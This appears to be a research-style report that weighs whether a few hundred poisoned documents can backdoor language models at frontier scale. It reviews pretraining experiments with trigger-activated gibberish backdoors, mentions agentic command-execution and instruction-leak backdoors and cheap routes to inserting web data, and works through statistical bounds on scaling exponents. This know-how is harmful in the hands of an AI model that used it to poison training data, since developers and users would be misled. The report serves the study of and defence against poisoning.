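# Do a few hundred poisoned documents suffice at frontier scale? What tests on small language models can show

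## What is claimed and the terms needed to judge it

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn largely from text that developers collect from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so an outsider may be able to get harmful examples into the training data without breaking into anything.

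In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that studies the risks of AI), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published an estimate of how many poisoned documents such an attack takes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes planting the same simple fault in language models of four sizes. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Models in production are much larger than any of the four, and their developers train them differently, so it is an open question whether a few hundred documents would be enough for them too.

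### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters (or weights). A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "13B" model has 13 billion. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. Poisoning exploits this difference, because a model learns planted patterns through the same procedure by which it learns grammar from clean text.

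Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and mostly unchecked collection of text. The resulting model has general abilities but is awkward to use, so developers put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. An attacker who poisons the pretraining data faces less scrutiny, since nobody can read trillions of tokens, but the planted behaviour has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards.

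Larger models usually get more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, for a fixed computing budget, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model. Researchers call a model trained at that ratio "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model in that work. Souly and colleagues kept to this ratio in their main comparison, training the 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion. Academic researchers cannot do the same at frontier scale, meaning the size, data and computing power of the strongest models in production. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so researchers study poisoning by training small models and extrapolating.

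### Backdoors and how to tell that one works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes the reference definitions in this field, defines poisoning broadly as any adversarial attack during the training stage (NIST, 2025). Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which the developer will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot, because the planted behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. NIST's first example is BadNets, from 2017, in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the attackers' chosen category and classified other images normally. In a language model, the trigger is typically a fixed string of characters or a phrase.

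At all four sizes, Souly and colleagues planted a "denial-of-service" backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour is low-stakes. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that researchers can test for it directly on a pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning.

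For behaviours that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Gibberish comes in degrees, so researchers use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are. If a judging model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ ),

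which is one divided by the (geometric) average probability. A text whose tokens each had a one-in-twenty chance scores 20. Random text scores far higher.

Two studies use reasonable but slightly different criteria for whether a backdoor works. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, count a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100, meaning an average token probability below 1%, and report the share of responses that are gibberish. Souly and colleagues average perplexity over many responses, with and without the trigger, and count an attack as successful when the trigger raises the average by more than 50.

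The threshold count is the smallest number of poisoned documents that reliably installs a backdoor in a given setup. The setup includes the behaviour, the trigger, the stage of training and the measure of success, so the threshold count for a backdoor that produces gibberish may not hold for other behaviours.

### A fixed rate or a fixed count

Suppose 250 poisoned documents suffice for a small model. There are two simple rules for estimating how many a larger model would require. Under the rate rule, the attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data (the poisoning rate), so the number of poisoned documents grows in proportion to the data. Under the count rule, the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents (the poison count), however much clean data the developer adds.

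The poisoned documents in the four-size experiment average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack required a constant rate of 0.0035%, the largest model would need roughly 5,400 poisoned documents, about 22 times as many. The table extends this arithmetic to a training set of one trillion tokens, a round number used for illustration.

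| Training tokens | Documents needed if the rate stays at 0.0035% | Documents needed if the count stays at 250 | Share of the data that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | about 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 1 trillion | about 20,800 | 250 | 0.00004% |

Suppose the threshold count is proportional to D^a, where D is the number of training tokens and a is the scaling exponent. Under the rate rule a is 1, and under the count rule it is 0, but intermediate values are also possible. If a were 0.5, going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would multiply the required number of documents by about 4.7, to about 1,160. Model size can have its own exponent, but size and data grow together in a Chinchilla-optimal series, so such a series alone shows only their combined effect. Evidence against the rate rule is therefore not in itself evidence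 for the strict count rule, and "near-constant" in the study's title allows an exponent slightly different from zero.

The two rules have different implications for how the risk changes as models grow. If the rate rule were right, an attacker on a large model would have to write and place an enormous volume of text, and Souly and colleagues note that the practical risk would then seem to shrink with scale. If the count rule is right, the number of documents needed stays the same while the number of places to plant them grows with the web crawl, so larger models become easier targets. Anthropic sensibly adds that attackers were never limited mainly by the number of documents they could write. Their harder problem is getting any text they control into the training set, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

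### Why earlier work counted in percentages

The rate rule was mostly a habit of measurement, and it began for a good reason. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could get poisoned material into a large dataset at all, which earlier research had tended to assume. They found that for $60 someone could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular collections of captioned images by buying expired web domains that the collections still linked to. They also estimated, conservatively by their account, that well-timed edits could have put altered text into 6.5% of the documents in a snapshot of English Wikipedia.

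It is natural to express how much of a dataset someone could alter as a share. Earlier work on poisoning also stated how much an attacker needs to alter as a share, often 0.01% of the data and sometimes as little as 0.001%. Carlini and colleagues could therefore compare the two directly, and they found that an attacker could alter more than was needed. Their own test attack, though, can equally be described as a count. They altered 1,000 images in a collection of about 400 million, or 0.00025%, and the trained model then misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

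Zhang and colleagues applied the percentage measure to language model pretraining. They assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, or one billion tokens in every trillion, and justified the figure with the Wikipedia estimate. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the dataset behind OLMo, an open family of language models, so an attacker working through Wikipedia alone might poison up to 0.27% of the dataset. At 0.1%, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The exception was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The gibberish attack was the most potent and remained clearly effective at 0.001%.

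Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, but they did not test the rate rule or claim to. As Souly and colleagues point out, every model trained on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.001% therefore meant one million poisoned tokens at every size, so comparing the models could not show whether the rate or the count mattered. Zhang and colleagues also left the effect of model size open. They found that larger models were more vulnerable to one attack, which makes the model repeat its confidential instructions, but they found no clear pattern for the other attacks.

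The results of Zhang and colleagues agree fairly well with the later ones when converted into counts. Their attack worked at 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, but no longer clearly worked at the next rate down, 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. That puts the threshold between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens. In the 2025 study, 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed and 250 (420,000) succeeded, so its threshold falls within that range. This agreement is weak evidence, because a tenfold range is easy to match by chance, the poisoned documents were of a different kind, and Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training. But the older data contain nothing that favours the rate rule over the count rule. In a 2025 presentation, Vassilev, of NIST, still gave the requirement as about 0.001% of the data.

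### Three claims under one headline

"A few hundred documents can poison a language model of any size" runs together three statements that need different evidence.

1. **The tested-sizes claim.** For this backdoor, the threshold count was similar in models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.
2. **The general claim.** The threshold count is constant, whatever the size of the model or of its training data.
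3. **The frontier claim.** A few hundred poisoned documents would suffice against the strongest models in production.

The tested-sizes claim is a report of an experiment with 72 training runs. "Similar" has a specific but fairly loose meaning here: at every size, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. The general claim is a law inferred from those sizes, and it holds only if the pattern continues everywhere beyond them. The frontier claim is about particular systems, with their own ratios of data to parameters, their own filters and long post-training.

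The general claim and the frontier claim do not imply each other. Under the count rule, the number of poisoned documents needed does not change with scale, but the rule does not specify that number. *SilentCall* (2026) reports an example from fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was a hidden tool call (a request from the model to an outside program). Over 161 runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data did not, which fits the count rule. Yet the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up 49% of the data, so the figure of 250 did not carry over. The reverse is also possible. If the threshold rose from 250 to 400 between the tested models and the frontier, the general claim would be strictly false but the frontier claim would be true.

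The institutions behind the study drew some of these distinctions themselves. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* applies the figure of 250 to "every model we tested", and Anthropic wrote that it was "still unclear if this pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors". Later research papers often cite the result without the qualification. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of whether text planted on web pages survives the filtering of training data, states that poisoning requires surprisingly few documents "regardless of model or dataset size". *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) states that attacks succeed with a constant number of examples, "around 250", as models and datasets grow. Both papers make the general claim but cite evidence for the tested-sizes claim. The tested-sizes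 claim may still support the general claim, and through it a claim about frontier models, and the rest of this report examines whether it does.

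## The pretraining experiment on four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch on poisoned data. The models were dense transformers in four sizes: 600M (600 million parameters), 2B, 7B and 13B. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and a "dense" one uses every parameter to process every token.

The researchers trained each model size on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double that amount, which makes eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, giving 24 configurations. They ran each configuration with three random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the parameters' starting values, so repeating a run with new seeds shows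 how much the outcome depends on chance.

The table gives the training tokens for each combination and, in brackets, the share that 250 poisoned documents make up. Most of the figures follow from 20 tokens per parameter and 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size | Half the optimal data | Optimal data | Double the optimal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6 billion (0.0070%) | 12 billion (0.0035%) | 24 billion (0.0018%) |
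| 2B | 20 billion (0.0021%) | 40 billion (0.0011%) | 80 billion (0.0005%) |
| 7B | – | 140 billion (0.0003%) | – |
| 13B | – | 260 billion (0.00016%) | – |

The empty cells are probably due to the computing power those runs would have needed. A run's computing needs are roughly proportional to its parameters times its tokens. By that measure, the nine 13B runs used over 70% of the experiment's computing power, and adding 13B runs with half and double the tokens would have nearly tripled the total.

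### A behaviour that is easy to measure

Each poisoned document in this experiment consists of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The backdoor comes from Zhang and colleagues, who thought some website owners might want it. A publisher could put the trigger on its own pages to prevent chatbots that retrieved them from writing anything useful from them.

Gibberish is useful to researchers because they can measure it without fine-tuning the model. Souly and colleagues explain in an appendix that a more worrying backdoor, such as one that makes a model comply with harmful requests, would have needed fine-tuning. A raw pretrained model has never learned to refuse, so it will continue a harmful text harmfully with or without the trigger, and the backdoor becomes visible only after safety training. The researchers would have had to finish every run and put every model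 through post-training before they could measure the backdoor.

Gibberish is convenient, but the same appendix counts it among the "trivial" cases, in which the trigger just makes the model's output distribution collapse. The model has almost nothing to learn from the random tokens except that, after the trigger, any token is about as likely as any other. To insert a particular flaw into computer code, a backdoored model would also have to learn what to write.

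The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 excerpts from the Pile, a large public collection of text, with and without the trigger at the end. Their criterion for success was an average rise of 50, above which they judged the text to be noticeably worse. The poisoned documents also open with text from the Pile, so the trigger appeared in similar surroundings in training and testing.

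This measure shows clearly that a model has changed, but less clearly by how much. An average over 300 prompts can't distinguish a mild disturbance on every prompt from complete gibberish on a few. If gibberish scored 500 points above normal text, an average increase of 50 could come from gibberish on one prompt in ten or from a 50-point increase on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by reporting the share of responses that were gibberish. Souly and colleagues also do not name the model that assigns the probabilities. If each model scored its own output, a perplexity of 400 at one size would not be quite comparable to 400 at another.

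Two controls are missing too. None of the 72 models had clean training data, although the runs with 100 documents partly make up for that, since they show what happens when a model has met the trigger and not learned the backdoor. And the researchers compared the trigger with no string at all, never with a similar-looking string. A model that wrote gibberish after any odd sequence of characters would therefore have passed the test. (In the separate experiments of the same paper, on an existing model, they did include such a comparison.)

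### Results at 100, 250 and 500 documents

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the average perplexity increase at the end of training was above 200, at least four times the required level. Requiring an increase of 100 or 150 would have given the same failures and successes. Without the trigger, the models still wrote normal text.

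This is a strong result for such a simple experiment, but it leaves a wide gap between the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked. One model size might have needed 110 documents and another 240, and the pattern of failures and successes would be the same.

The curves of perplexity during training give more detail. Souly and colleagues published them only as charts and released no code or data, so the figures below are approximate readings from the curves Anthropic published. The figures are for models trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, except that the last row also includes the 600M and 2B models trained on half and double that amount.

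| Reading from the published curves | 600M | 2B | 7B and 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents: share of training completed when the rise begins | 75% | 45% | 55–60% |
| 250 documents: perplexity increase late in training | 240 | 410–520 | 400–500 |
| 500 documents: share of training completed when the rise begins | 20–25% | 20–25% | 20–25% |
| 500 documents: perplexity increase at the end | 355–460 | 355–460 | 355–460 |
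| Poisoned documents seen when the rise comes | 150–250 | 100–200 | from 100–125 |

With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four model sizes are hard to tell apart, and most lie within one another's error bands (the range from the lowest to the highest of the three seeds). Anthropic reasonably calls this pattern "especially clear".

With 250 documents, the models differed. The 600M model responded last and ended at about half the level of the others. It still passed the test easily, but would have failed if the required increase had been 300. So the abstract's statement that 250 documents "similarly" compromise every size is accurate about whether the attack succeeded, but less accurate about how strong the effect was.

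The final value for the 600M model is probably low because its curve began to rise late, with only a quarter of the training left. That last quarter contained about 60 more poisoned documents, and training may have stopped before the rise was complete. The runs with 500 documents support this explanation, because in those runs the 600M model reached the same level as the others. The late start still needs to be explained.

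Plotting perplexity against the number of poisoned documents seen shows the same delay. Perplexity rises at about 150 to 250 documents for the 600M model, while for the 7B and 13B models it stays flat until about 100 to 125 and then climbs steeply. These ranges are only loosely comparable, since the first covers the rise itself and the second only its beginning. For a fairer comparison, the starting points in the table convert to about 190 documents for the 600M model, 110 for the 2B model, and 140 to 150 for the 7B and 13B models.

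The 600M model took longer to learn the backdoor than the 13B model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times as large. If the rate rule were right, the 600M model should have learned it faster. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, as earlier research had found for language models in general. But the 2B model responded before the two larger ones, so at most the curves suggest that the smallest model is slower, and they show no steady trend from 2B upwards.

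Small differences between the curves deserve little weight. The charts for the 2B model seem inconsistent. In the chart that compares model sizes at 250 documents, the trigger raises the model's perplexity by 410 to 520 late in training. But in the chart of perplexity against documents seen, the total perplexity of the 2B model with optimal data is only about 200 to 320 after the trigger. An increase can't be larger than the total, and neither account explains the difference. The number of documents seen is also an expected value, because the researchers placed the documents at random. This is a minor problem, since halfway through a run with 250 documents, the actual number will usually be within about 8 of the expected 125.

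Locating the threshold more precisely would have required complete runs with, say, 125, 150 and 200 documents, and the experiment had none. On the curves, the 7B and 13B models begin to respond at 100 to 125 documents, just above the dose that failed, so perhaps 150 would have been enough for them, but a point partway along a curve is not equivalent to a complete run with that many documents. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, as training goes on. If these runs followed that practice, a model in a 500-document run reached its 100th poisoned document early, while its parameters were still moving fast, whereas a model in a 100-document run reached its 100th at the very end.

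### Separating model size from data

In the main series of four models, the larger models were trained on more data, so the experiment mostly did not test model size and dataset size separately. UK AISI's summary that the required number of documents does not increase with model or dataset size is a fair description of the outcome, but it suggests that the two were tested separately. Souly and colleagues note in their introduction that more clean text might make a backdoor harder to plant while more parameters make it easier, and that the two effects could roughly cancel.

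The half and double runs are informative because they vary the clean data fourfold while the model stays the same. For both the 600M and the 2B model, the rise came after about the same number of poisoned documents at all three amounts of data.

Comparing doses in these runs gives an even more direct argument against the rate rule. The 600M model did not learn the backdoor from 100 documents in 6 billion tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.0028%, but did learn it from 250 documents in 24 billion tokens, a rate of only 0.0018%. Likewise, the 2B model failed to learn it at 0.0008% (100 documents in 20 billion tokens) but succeeded at 0.0005% (250 documents in 80 billion). If the rate alone decided the outcome, a model could not fail at a higher rate and succeed at a lower one. Each comparison stays within one model size, so faster learning in larger models cannot explain the result.

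The researchers did not vary the amount of data at 7B and 13B, so no such comparison exists for those sizes. Comparing runs with different numbers of poisoned documents is a weaker substitute. By its 125th poisoned document, a 13B model has trained on about 130 billion tokens in a run with 250 poisoned documents, but only about 65 billion in a run with 500. The two curves still rise at nearly the same number of poisoned documents, which suggests that doubling the clean text between poisoned documents makes little difference at 13B. However, this comparison covers only a factor of two, and the models are at different stages of training.

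The experiment includes almost no opposite comparison, with the data held fixed and the size changed. Only one pair of models comes close to testing size on its own, although Anthropic heads the main result "Model size does not matter for poisoning success". The pair is the 600M model trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2B model trained on 20 billion. The rise came at about 100 to 200 poisoned documents for the 2B model and 150 to 250 for the 600M model, which fits the idea that larger models need somewhat fewer. But the ranges overlap, and the models also differ in tokens per parameter. The 600M model had 40, twice the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, and the 2B model had only 10.

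There is no comparable pair above 2B. The closest is the 2B model trained on 80 billion tokens and the 7B model trained on 140 billion, 1.75 times as much. The evidence that the amount of clean data hardly matters therefore comes mainly from the two smallest models. Results for the larger models show only that the outcome stayed the same when size and data increased together.

### Conditions that stayed the same in every run

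All 72 models were dense transformers, so the experiment did not test designs that use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper also omits several training details, including the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment) and the source of the clean text. The learning rate is the most important omission because in the paper's fine-tuning experiments, an attacker needed more poisoned examples when the rate was lower, and developers commonly use lower rates for larger models. If the researchers did so here, the attack succeeded on the larger models despite a setting that made it harder. If they used the same rate for all sizes, the runs were less like ordinary practice.

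The researchers themselves inserted the poisoned documents into the training data, which is the right choice for studying how a model learns from them. The count of 250 therefore includes only documents that reach the model, and an attacker who loses some to filtering would have to publish more.

Every run also used the same behaviour, and others may be much harder to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. One test used a rare string as the trigger and about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as 250 of the gibberish documents contain. Their largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. With ordinary file paths as the trigger, the figure was 92.7%, so the choice of trigger matters too. These agents had also been through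 post-training.

Finally, the 72 models never went through post-training, and Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives it under realistic conditions. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did survive post-training, but clearly only with more than twice as many poisoned tokens as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain.

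## What four model sizes can and cannot rule out

Even for this one backdoor in dense models, the number of poisoned documents needed could follow quite different trends across model sizes and still stay between the dose that failed and the dose that worked. Souly and colleagues published no exponent or interval for these 72 runs, so the calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named.

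### How steep a trend the doses allow

At every size, the threshold count lies between 100 and 250 documents. Suppose it follows a power law in the number of parameters, P:

threshold count = c × P^b

Here c is a constant and b is the scaling exponent for size and data together, since the two grew in step. The steepest rise that fits the results starts at about 100 documents for the 600M model and reaches 250 for the 13B model. That is a factor of 2.5 in documents over a factor of 21.7 in parameters, so

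b = ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 = 0.916 / 3.08 ≈ 0.30.

The steepest fall is as steep as the steepest rise, with b at about −0.30. Every exponent between those limits fits the observed failures and successes. The table shows extrapolations from several of them to a model with one trillion parameters, 77 times as many as the largest model tested.

| Exponent b | Threshold at 600M | Threshold at 13B | Threshold at 1 trillion parameters |
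|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 250 | about 910 |
| 0.20 | 120 | about 220 | about 530 |
| 0 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| −0.30 | 250 | 100 | about 27 |
| 1 (proportional) | about 12, although 100 failed | 250 | about 19,000 |

The doses clearly rule out a threshold that grows in proportion to model size. If the threshold were 100 documents at 600M parameters, proportional growth would put it above 2,100 at 13B, where 250 were enough. The doses also rule out growth with the square root of model size, which would have required about 465. But they do not establish that the threshold is constant, since one that rises from 120 to 220 documents fits them just as well.

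The general claim therefore remains unproven. The range from 27 to 910 is less of a problem for the frontier claim, because even 910 documents are a tiny amount of text. They would make up less than a ten-millionth of the training data for a frontier model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

The 2B and 7B models do not tighten the bound, because a power law that stays between 100 and 250 documents at 600M and 13B also stays there at the sizes in between. Testing more doses would have helped more than testing more intermediate sizes. If runs with 150 and 200 documents had shown that the threshold lay between those two numbers at both 600M and 13B, the exponent would have been between about −0.09 and 0.09.

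### The assumption of one unbroken power law

All these extrapolations assume that the same power law continues from 13 billion parameters to a trillion. If the threshold instead stayed at 250 documents up to 100 billion parameters and then grew in proportion to model size, the four tested models would have behaved as they did, but poisoning a trillion-parameter model would take 2,500 documents. No analysis of the tested range can rule out a change in the trend beyond it, however many runs it includes. Ruling one out requires tests on larger models or a good theory of why the count should stay flat.

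*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports scaling curves for four model sizes and two kinds of poison, gibberish and an abrupt switch to French. For each model, the fitted slope and intercept changed as training went on. Each slope describes a single model, so it is not an exponent for growth with model size and does not contradict the bounds above. But the changes suggest that an exponent measured at one stage of training may not hold at another, which makes it harder to justify using a single exponent to extrapolate across a large change in scale.

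### Data and size may cancel

The runs with half and double the optimal data vary the clean text fourfold. Over that range, the doses alone allow the threshold to rise by up to 2.5 times, which gives an exponent for data of at most ln 2.5 / ln 4, or about 0.66. This again excludes proportional growth, but the bound is weak because, at that exponent, a hundred times as much clean text would still multiply the threshold by about 21.

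So the doses do not rule out the cancellation that Souly and colleagues raise in their introduction. Suppose the threshold grows with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. It would then be the same at all four sizes, because every model in the main series had about 20 tokens per parameter. Going from half to double the data would only double the threshold, and both values could fall between the doses of 100 and 250. But a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter would need about 3.2 times as many poisoned documents as the models in the main series.

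If model size and data each have their own exponent, the exponent for size could be anywhere from about −0.69 to 0.69, based on all eight combinations of size and data. That range is more than twice as wide as the range for their combined effect.

### The learning curves are finer evidence

The learning curves limit the exponents much more tightly than the doses do. If the rises in Anthropic's charts for the 600M and 2B models agree to within 25% across the three amounts of data, the exponent for data is at most about 0.16, a quarter of the limit set by the doses.

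The runs with 500 poisoned documents give the tightest bound on the combined trend. At all four sizes, the rise began after 20–25% of training, when the model had seen about 100 to 125 of those documents. A power law that stays within that range has an exponent between about −0.07 and 0.07. If it held up to a trillion parameters, the number of poisoned documents seen before the rise would change by less than 40%.

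This is the best evidence for near-constancy in the pretraining experiment, but it concerns where the response starts, which is not quite the same as the threshold count. For the 600M model, the response started at about 190 documents in the runs with 250 and between 100 and 125 in the runs with 500, so a bound on the starting point only loosely bounds the threshold.

In the same paper, Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, with a backdoor that makes the model answer in German. The ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those figures limit the exponent for data to about 0.13 (ln 1.8 / ln 100) over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes, compared with a factor of four in pretraining. However, they come from one model at one size, and from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

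### What a regression on four points would give

Suppose researchers knew the exact threshold at each size. They could then plot the logarithm of the threshold against the logarithm of model size and fit a straight line, whose slope is the exponent. How precisely would four points determine that exponent?

The answer depends on how far the points scatter around the line. Assume a scatter of 20%, so that a typical threshold lies about 20% above or below the fitted value. The standard error of the slope is then the scatter divided by the spread of the sizes:

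standard error = 0.20 / √5.60 ≈ 0.085

The 5.60 is the sum of the squared distances of the four log sizes from their average. A 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by the standard error times a factor that depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of fitted values. A line has two fitted values, its height and slope, so four points leave two degrees of freedom. *Critical Values of Student's t Distribution*, a standard table, gives a factor of 4.303 for two degrees of freedom, so the interval is about ±0.36.

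Most of that width comes from estimating the scatter from so few points. If the researchers knew the scatter was 20%, the factor would be 1.96 and the interval only about ±0.17. The table compares this design with two others. The last column is the factor by which the average threshold at a trillion parameters could lie above or below the fitted line.

| Design, with 20% scatter | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval on the exponent | Uncertainty at 1 trillion parameters |
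|---|---|---|---|
| Four sizes, one threshold each | 2 | ±0.36 | a factor of 8.4 |
| The same four sizes and a 70B model | 3 | ±0.18 | a factor of 2.6 |
| Four sizes, three seeds each, treated as 12 independent points | 10 | ±0.11 | a factor of 1.9 |

Adding one 70B model would halve the interval. It would extend the range of sizes and add a degree of freedom to the current two, which makes a large difference with so few.

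The 20% is an assumption, but it does not seem too pessimistic. A line fitted to the four starting points in the runs with 250 documents (about 190, 110, 145 and 145) has a slope of −0.06, with a scatter of about 26%. The 95% interval for the slope is roughly −0.52 to 0.41, which is wider than the bound from the doses. This is because the regression has to allow for the scatter being larger than it looks, whereas the doses give hard limits if the failures and successes are reliable.

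### When seeds count as independent evidence

Researchers trained three models of each size, but the repeats don't add more sizes, so the third row of the table doesn't apply. Counting them as if they did would be similar to what biologists call pseudoreplication, such as measuring ten rats on three days and treating the 30 data points as 30 rats. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, examined a random sample of published experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Nearly half had this problem, and only 22% had clearly replicated the right unit.

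The analogy is imperfect. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest independent entity that can receive its own treatment. A training run meets that definition, since a researcher can choose the size of each run separately. Three runs at 13B are therefore three experimental units, while three measurements of one rat all come from a single unit.

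The three runs at each model size share settings such as the learning rate, so their thresholds may not be independent. If the learning rate chosen for the 2B models happens to suit the backdoor, all three 2B runs will have a low threshold, and more seeds will only measure that low value more precisely. If quirks like this cause the 20% scatter, there are only four independent points and the interval is ±0.36. The narrower interval of ±0.11 is right if the scatter comes only from chance within each run and the thresholds otherwise lie on a straight line, since there are then 12 independent points.

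The unit of analysis also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Seeds are the natural unit for comparing these particular 2B models with these particular 13B models. But the general claim is about sizes nobody has trained, and the four sizes tested are a small sample for supporting it. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes the same distinction for mice, where repeated measurements of one mouse can produce false positives if the experiment aims to understand a larger population.

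Three seeds also give little evidence of how reliable a dose is. If all three runs with 250 documents succeeded at some size, the 95% lower limit on the true success rate would be 37%, and a true rate of 50% would produce that result one time in eight. Likewise, three failures at 100 documents are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Pooling all eight combinations of size and data raises the lower limit for 250 documents to 88%, but pooling assumes that the rate is the same at every size, which the experiment was partly designed to test.

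Training is largely stable across random seeds, with some exceptions, according to *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The exceptions may matter for a backdoor that appears abruptly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that for some abilities, models of the same size split into two groups, with some seeds succeeding and others failing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps in small Pythia models to the moment when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs (attention is how a transformer relates tokens to one another). Neither paper tested backdoors. If backdoors behave similarly, the probability of success rises gradually with the number of poisoned documents, and the limits of 100 and 250 are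 less exact than the exponent bounds above assume.

### Testing for equality

Anthropic describes attack success as "nearly identical" across the four sizes, and Souly and colleagues point to "overlapping variance ranges" in the runs with 500 documents. Both descriptions fit the charts, but the curves could overlap either because the models respond alike or because three seeds are too few to reveal a difference.

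Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, write that a non-significant result shows only the absence of strong evidence for a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that no experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero. An experiment can show that a difference is too small to matter, if researchers first decide how small that is.

In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then test two hypotheses, that the true difference lies above the upper margin and that it lies below the lower one. If they can reject both, the difference is negligible by that standard. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference falls entirely inside the margin.

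Pharmacologists already apply this to power laws. In *Confidence Interval Criteria for Assessment of Dose Proportionality*, Smith, Vandenhende and colleagues (2000) examined whether the amount of a drug in the blood rises in proportion to the dose, which means an exponent of 1. One of their examples shows how "no significant difference" can mislead. Over a tenfold range of doses, the 90% interval for the exponent of total exposure ran from 0.815 to 1.0005. Because the interval includes 1, an ordinary test at that level would have found no significant departure from proportionality. But the interval extended well outside their margin, so they classed the result as inconclusive. They calculated that the data supported proportionality only over about a 3.3-fold range of doses.

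The method carries over directly to poisoning, with an exponent of 0 in place of 1. If m is the largest change in the threshold worth ignoring and r is the ratio of the largest model to the smallest, the exponent must lie within

± ln m / ln r.

The margin for the exponent narrows as the range of model sizes widens, because even a small exponent produces a large change over a wide enough range. Drug regulators commonly allow a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, which over a 21.7-fold range of sizes means an exponent within ±0.07. For exploratory work, Hummel and colleagues proposed looser limits of 0.5 and 2, which *Pharmacokinetic/Pharmacodynamic Modeling of a Cell-Penetrating Peptide Phosphorodiamidate Morpholino Oligomer in mdx Mice* adopts. Over the same range of sizes, those limits allow an exponent within ±0.23.

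With 20% scatter, none of the three designs in the table above could pass the stricter test. The looser one separates them:

- Four sizes give a 90% interval of ±0.25, which is wider than the margin, so the test would be inconclusive even if the fitted exponent were exactly zero.
- With the 70B model the interval shrinks to ±0.13, but the longer range also tightens the margin to ±0.15. The design passes only if the fitted exponent is almost exactly zero.
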